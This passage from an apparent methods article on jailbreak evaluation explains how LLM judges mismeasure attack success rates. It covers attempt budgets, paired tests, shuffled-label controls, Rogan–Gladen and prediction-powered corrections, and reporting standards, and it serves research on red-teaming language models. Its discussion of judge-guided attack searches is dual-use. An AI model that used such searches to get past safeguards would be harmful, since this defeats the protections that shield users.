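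The validity of a success rate also depends on the requests. One widely cited study reported that attacks in its "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it for one, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Even a judge that detected compliance perfectly would give a misleading success rate on requests like these.

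### Attempts, paired tests and repeated runs

Unequal numbers of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when the judge stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna 7B, using the StrongREJECT rubric to measure success. When the first attack got one response per request and the second could generate up to 25, the first succeeded 32% of the time and the second 64%. When each could generate up to five, the first succeeded 66% of the time and the second 16%.

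The 25-response attack also ran only one of its five separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Attacks with the same number of responses can also use different amounts of compute, because some call other models to write and score each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets and counting the extra calls. They also recommend sending the unaltered requests as many times as the attack is allowed to try, which shows how much of its success comes from repetition.

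#### Paired tests by request

A fair comparison tests both attacks on the same requests, so evaluators should compare the outcomes request by request. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they make an analysis more precise without extra resources. Some requests are harder than others for every attack, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

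In the invented example, the reference grader found 38 successes for the old attack and 44 for the new one. The strength of this evidence depends on which requests changed:

| Only the new attack succeeded | Only the old attack succeeded | p-value from McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.39 |

The gain is 6 points in every row, but only the top row's would be significant at the usual 5% level. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two success rates.

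Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula to work out how many shared test cases a comparison needs. For yes-or-no outcomes, an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the 5% level requires about

$$N = \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

requests, where $d$ is the share on which the two attacks have different outcomes. With a gap of 6 points and different outcomes on 14% of requests, that is about 300 requests. Treating the two sets of outcomes as unrelated would raise the requirement to about 1,050 requests for each attack. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard of language models, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many cases as the unpaired one.

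Evaluators can test the interaction in the same way. For each request, they calculate how much switching judges changed the new attack's verdict and subtract how much it changed the old attack's. The average of these differences is the interaction, and resampling the requests shows how uncertain it is. If an attack makes several attempts per request, evaluators should still record one outcome for each request.

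#### Repeating the whole search

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a difference in results and a difference in the methods that produced them. A paired test on one run of each attack can show that the results differ, but only repeated runs can show whether one attack is usually better, because a search started with a different random seed will find different responses. Drawing more responses within a single search doesn't replace repeating the whole search, including any rewriting of the scoring prompt.

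The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. If the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of four percentage points, as in the rough estimate for AMIS, detecting a true gain of 6 points would take about six pairs of runs, and a gain of 2 points would take more than 30. Evaluators with a small budget may do better to look for large effects than to run many small ablations once each.

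### Rewriting the prompt against shuffled labels

The AMIS experiments left open whether tuning helped by matching the labels or merely by varying the scoring prompt's wording. A control with shuffled labels can distinguish these explanations. Evaluators run three versions of the search with the same models, attempts and starting prompt:

1. The scoring prompt never changes.
2. The rewriting model revises the prompt after each round, but the program has randomly reassigned the success labels among the logged responses.
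3. The rewriting model revises the prompt just as often, using the correct labels.

The reference grader then assesses each version's results, averaged over several runs. If the success rates were 38%, 43% and 44%, most of the benefit would come from changing the prompt, not from matching the labels. If they were 38%, 38% and 44%, the benefit would come from matching the labels.

Other machine-learning studies use similar controls. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), classifiers trained on correct labels were 69% to 91% accurate on a task with three possible answers. Training on shuffled labels reduced their average accuracy to 33%, which is chance. *ReplayLens* (2026) shuffled labels within each of 192 blocks of training data, so each block kept its mix of labels, and fixed the resulting rule before testing it on correct held-out labels. The small gain from the original labels became a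 loss in all five shuffled versions.

Prompt rewriting may not fall to chance in the same way, because a classifier learns the task only from its labels, whereas a rewriting model starts with rough knowledge of what makes a good scoring rubric. It may improve a badly written prompt even when the feedback is meaningless. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* gives a further reason to check. In its experiments, rewriting from written feedback often improved results, but not in the way the usual comparison with mathematical optimisation suggests.

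*STEVE* (2026), a study of prompt rewriting, suggests that the feedback matters for accuracy. Feedback on failed cases improved prompts after one round, while a prompt rewritten only from feedback on correct cases, which the researchers compare to a random disturbance, ended up worse than the original. This makes it less likely that arbitrary rewriting would improve a judge's accuracy, though the resulting variety of prompts could still help an attack search.

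One run of the control would not be enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a language model using random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right. Of 32 runs on ordinary mathematics questions, three ended with scores more than ten points higher than at the start, and 15 ended at 5% or below. An evaluator who saw only one of the three improved runs could conclude that random rewards work well.

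#### What shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling doesn't change the overall proportion of successes, so the tuner can still learn from that proportion. When most attempts fail, the AMIS alignment score rewards a judge for always answering 1, so the control would push the scoring prompt towards low scores.

A judge's expected class-balanced alignment on random labels is 50, whatever scores it gives. An evaluator who uses the shuffled control should therefore tune both prompts with class-balanced alignment. Otherwise, the control will differ from the starting prompt in strictness as well as in wording.

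How the program shuffles the labels also matters. Shuffling across the whole log destroys any connection between the labels and the responses. Shuffling only among attempts at the same request keeps the information about which requests are easy, so the control tests whether the tuner has learned to tell good attempts at a request from bad ones. Requests whose attempts all failed would still have correct labels, though, so some real information would remain.

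A simpler control can show how much of a gain comes from strictness alone. Marchenko and Somov compared their tuned prompts with 11 one-line edits of the original prompt, which changed only its rule for uncertain cases. On one set of English comments, they used these edits to estimate how well a prompt could do, through a change in strictness alone, on the group the original handled worst. Only 5 of 25 tuned prompts beat that estimate. On comments in several languages, one tuned prompt was 5.1 points more accurate on Amharic than the best edit, with almost the same false alarm rate, so a change in strictness could not explain its gain.

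Tuning could make similar edits to an attack judge's rule for borderline responses. If a one-line change in strictness helps the search as much as several rounds of tuning, the tuning has done little more than change the cut-off.

### Agreement with the labels and usefulness to a search

A scoring prompt can match the labels better without guiding a search better. Landesberg tested this by rescaling five judges' scores to bring them closer to the reference labels without changing the order of the scores. The correlation with the labels rose by about 23% on average. But when the judges chose among answers, they captured almost the same share of the possible improvement as before, because they still preferred the same answers.

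Easy cases can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation with the labels rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between similar answers. Flat refusals could have the same effect in an attack log. A judge that rejects all of them will agree with most of the labels, but the search depends on how well it ranks the other responses.

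A pilot with 24 prompts came closest to the conditions of an attack search, because all the candidate answers to a prompt came from the same model. The judge's overall correlation with the reference labels was 0.70, but it picked the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and captured 2.2% of the possible improvement. The exact figures are uncertain with so few prompts, but they show that a judge can correlate fairly well with the labels overall and still be almost useless for picking the best answer to a prompt.

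Comparing answers in pairs is not a reliable fix either. It helped when choosing between two answers, but when Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and took cost into account, it did worse than ordinary scores for both judges tested.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when judges guided training. They trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge's verdicts as rewards. The judge marked each criterion true or false in one version and gave a rating from 0 to 10 in the other. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models' answers.

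Ratings produced the better average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the results depended on the judge:

| Judge used in training | Effect of ratings on the judge's accuracy | Comparisons in which ratings trained the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in all 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

Ratings made one judge less accurate, but it usually trained better models with them. The other judge usually became more accurate with ratings but did not usually train better models. One likely reason ratings could improve training despite lower accuracy is that they produced fewer ties in all eight settings, which gave the models more differences to learn from. An evaluator who tuned a judge used for training only for accuracy could have rejected the more useful version.

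Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one comparison. The accuracy labels came from a vote of three models, not from people. One of the three was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the final grader. It belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so some of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent usefulness as a judge could come from preferences the two models share.

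Zhang and colleagues also used judges to choose among finished answers without further training. The chosen answer beat a single ordinary answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. Useful answers were probably more common in these tests than real successes are in an attack on a robust model, so the result may not carry over to searches where nearly every candidate fails.

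The same judges were less dependable when they rated unfinished answers and the search developed only the most promising ones. On scientific questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 without search. With GPT-OSS-20B guiding the search, it scored 40.5 with the smallest search and 51.0 with the largest. A judge that can recognise a good finished answer may still be bad at predicting which unfinished answers will turn out well.

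Attack searches similarly rely on the guiding judge to choose which failed attempts to develop. The most direct test of this ability is to run the same search with each candidate judge for the same number of attempts and compare how many real successes the reference grader finds.

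## Correcting and reporting the success rate

Evaluators can still get a usable success rate from an imperfect judge if they know how often it makes each kind of mistake. To find out, they freeze the attack and the scoring prompt, have people label a fresh sample of the responses, and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues for the rate that a judge reports on average, $p = \text{sensitivity} \times \alpha + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \alpha)$, can be solved for the true success rate $\alpha$:

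$$\alpha = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

If a judge counts 60% of an attack's responses as successes, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected rate is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. A new attack might also get 60%, but with the judge counting more of its failed responses as successes, so that specificity falls to 0.6. Its corrected rate is then 0.2/0.5, or 40%, which is 17 points lower than the first attack's.

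The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags real successes and real failures equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the reported rate or in the measured sensitivity and specificity. The estimate can be negative, as when a judge with a specificity of 0.8 flags only 15% of responses. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1.

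The interval has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the reported rate. With $n$ judged responses, and separate labelled responses that include $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ real failures, the variance is about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

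With 400 judged responses and 100 labelled cases of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for the corrected rate of 57% and about 16 points for the corrected rate of 40%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's mistakes would report 60% for both attacks, plus or minus 5 points.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged cases and 200 labelled ones. The uncorrected rate was too high on average whenever the true rate was below 75%, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

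They also tried the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. It removed most of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide. In both tests the judge had the same underlying error rates on the labelled and unlabelled cases, which evaluators can't assume when they move to a new attack.

### Precision scaling and prediction-powered inference

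Precision scaling multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. It needs the fewest labels, because people read only the responses the judge flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used it for its corrected rates. But it leaves out every success the judge missed, so it estimates the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity. In the first example above, precision is 86% and the scaled rate is 51%, while the true rate is 57%.

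Gao recommends correcting the judge's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, and reporting the result along with the judge's precision and sensitivity. On Gao's labelled responses, where the true rate was 45.3%, this correction lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 52.9% to 44%, which is close to the true rate because the classifier misses very few successes. But it lowers Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the true rate, because nearly all of that judge's error came from missed successes.

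Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels on a random sample of all the responses, flagged or not. It calculates how much the judge's success rate exceeds the human rate on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the remaining responses. For example, if the judge flags 122 of 200 sampled responses and people count 115 as successes, the judge's rate is 3.5 points too high, so a rate of 60% on the remaining responses is corrected to 56.5%.

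A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the human-labelled success rate in the sample, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the judge's success rates on the unlabelled responses and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best $\lambda$ approaches 0 as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge does little to worsen the estimate.

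Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 2,000 responses of which people label a random 200:

| Sensitivity, specificity | True rate | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95% | 40% | 6.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
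| 90%, 80% | 57% | 6.9 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 90%, 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 60%, 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 35.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |

In the second row, the PPI++ estimate is about as precise as one from 364 human labels, so the judge's verdicts on the other 1,800 responses add roughly as much precision as 160 more human labels would. In the last row, the verdicts add almost no precision, and the Rogan–Gladen interval is too wide to use.

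Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted people's preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons labelled, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The human labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision.

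Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction with unlimited judge verdicts is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met these conditions, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. For an attack that rarely works, evaluators may therefore get a more precise estimate by labeling a random sample and not using the judge.

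One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it allows for a change in the success rate between the labelled sample and the new responses. Suppose evaluators label responses from an old attack that succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge would report a success rate of 34%, which is 14 points too high. If it then reported 60% for a new attack, PPI would subtract the same 14 points and get 46%, while Rogan–Gladen would correctly get 57%. Rogan–Gladen works here only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both attacks.

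### Reusing error rates from another attack or prompt

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key supplied the true labels. In one version of the correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

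On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
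| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Using the same error rates for both models made the comparison much worse than leaving it uncorrected. Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

A little algebra explains the wrong sign. When two attacks or models, A and B, share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is

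$$\hat{\alpha}_B - \hat{\alpha}_A = \frac{p_B - p_A}{J}$$

If the judge is better than chance, a shared correction can never change which attack ranks higher. When the judge ranks two attacks wrongly, the correction keeps the wrong order and widens the gap. In the example with two attacks at 60%, the corrected rates would be tied.

Fiedler suggests reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, as a warning sign. Using one correction for both models can still give a wrong result when that difference isn't statistically significant. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges, and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

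The same algebra applies to attacks, although these were exam answers. Attack evaluators have even more reason to expect error rates to differ between attacks, because a search guided by the judge selects responses that the judge overrates. They should therefore label a separate sample for every attack they compare.

A new version of the scoring prompt can change the error rates just as much. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in the judge's prompt. Using a larger share of "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving the judge's agreement with people. An equal change towards "no" had no comparable effect. A tuner that adds labelled examples to a scoring prompt could cause this kind of shift between versions.

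Evaluators can measure a new prompt's error rates without new human labels by running it on the responses people have already labelled, as long as nobody used those labels to write or choose the prompt.

### Which responses to label

Evaluators can't reuse the tuning labels to correct the success rate, because the chosen prompt's error rates on those labels will usually be too low (the winner's curse). Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge would then report a success rate of 23.5%. If the prompt happened to reach a specificity of 0.9 on the tuning labels, the corrected rate would be 17%, more than three times the true rate.

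Labels from another model are also unsuitable, even fresh ones, because the correction would only recover the success rate according to that model.

#### Sampling flagged and rejected responses

When an attack seldom works, a simple random sample contains few responses that the judge flagged. It is usually better to sample the flagged and rejected responses separately and weight each group by its size. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 2,000 responses, and people label 100 from each group. They find 60 real successes among the flagged responses and 2 among the rejected ones. The estimated success rate is

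$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 7.8\%$$

Precision scaling would give 6%, because it omits the second term.

Sensitivity and specificity need the same weights. In the raw sample, the judge caught 60 of 62 successes, or 97%, but its weighted sensitivity is 6/7.8, or 77%. Its specificity is 71% without the weights and 96% with them. Putting the unweighted figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a success rate of −28%.

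The weighted estimate stays valid even if the judge is poor, because validity comes from sampling at random within each group and weighting the results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence, where the estimate stays valid even if the grouping is inaccurate. According to Chen and colleagues' results, the weighted average for yes-or-no verdicts is also asymptotically as precise as the best version of PPI++ when people label a simple random sample.

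*Dear Algo* (2026), a study of a search and recommendation system, used this design to check a judge with three possible verdicts. People labelled 90 of the 2,212 records that the judge had called irrelevant, 120 of the 14,138 it had called partly relevant, and 90 of the 32,526 it had called relevant. Each label therefore represents about 25 records in the irrelevant group and about 361 in the relevant group. The researchers locked the judge's configuration before the audit and excluded records that had appeared in earlier pilot samples.

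Rejected responses often contribute most of the uncertainty, because each missed success found in the sample represents many more among the responses that weren't checked. In the attack example, the exact 95% interval for 2 successes in 100 is 0.2% to 7%, so missed successes could add anything from 0.2 to 6.3 points to the overall rate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in an audit of faulty reference answers in a database benchmark. Experts checked all 73 flagged questions and samples of the others. Three quarters of the variance in the estimated fault rate came from a group of questions that the automatic check never examined.

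#### Requests with several attempts

If evaluators count a request as broken when any of $N$ attempts succeeds, they need the judge's error rates for whole requests. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the complete procedure for selecting and combining responses. With ten independent attempts and a specificity of 98% per response, the judge correctly clears an unbroken request only $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, of the time. Sensitivity rises from 90% per response to 92% for a request with exactly one real success, because a judge that misses the success may still mistake one of the nine failures for a success.

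Suppose the judge counts 30% of requests as broken, and each request that really breaks does so exactly once. Correcting this rate with response-level error rates would give 32%, while using request-level error rates gives 16%. Multiplying a request-level success rate by response-level precision is also wrong, because a request with several flagged responses has several chances to include a real success.

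To measure request-level errors, evaluators draw a random sample of requests, including some that the judge counted as unbroken. People then read the responses to each request until they find a real success or run out. With 100 attempts per request, this could mean reading thousands of responses. Labeling only the highest-scoring response to each sampled request takes less work. The share of these responses that are real successes estimates a lower bound on the any-of-$N$ rate.

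Kaur gives an example of how unclear units can make a published result hard to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

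### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to tell how evaluators built the judge, what they counted and how large the judge's errors were. A report should therefore include:

- The frozen scoring prompt in full, the exact version of the judge model, its settings, the cut-off for success, and the treatment of outputs that the program couldn't read.
- The success criterion and the source of the labels, including the instructions to raters, whether raters knew which attack they were reading, and how they settled disagreements.
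- The number of labelled requests and responses in the tuning, validation and test sets and in the sample used for correction, with confirmation that no request appears in more than one of them.
- The number of scoring prompts tried, the rule for choosing among them, and how many times anyone looked at the test results.
- The attempts allowed per request, the rule for stopping early, the calls to other models, and whether the success rate counts requests or responses. Results for the unaltered requests, with the same number of attempts, belong here too.
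- Every saved response, including those the judge rejected. Evaluators can restrict access to harmful material and still let qualified researchers regrade it.
- Old attacks' saved responses regraded with the new judge, and the new attack's responses graded with the old one.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each attack, with intervals. If J is low or differs between attacks, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.
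- The judge's raw success rate next to the reference-graded rate, with the latter's interval, the method of correction, and the sources of variation that the interval covers. Evaluators who resample to get the interval should resample whole requests. Even a rate of zero needs an upper bound: according to Kaur, zero harmful outputs from 520 independent prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.57%, at 95% confidence.
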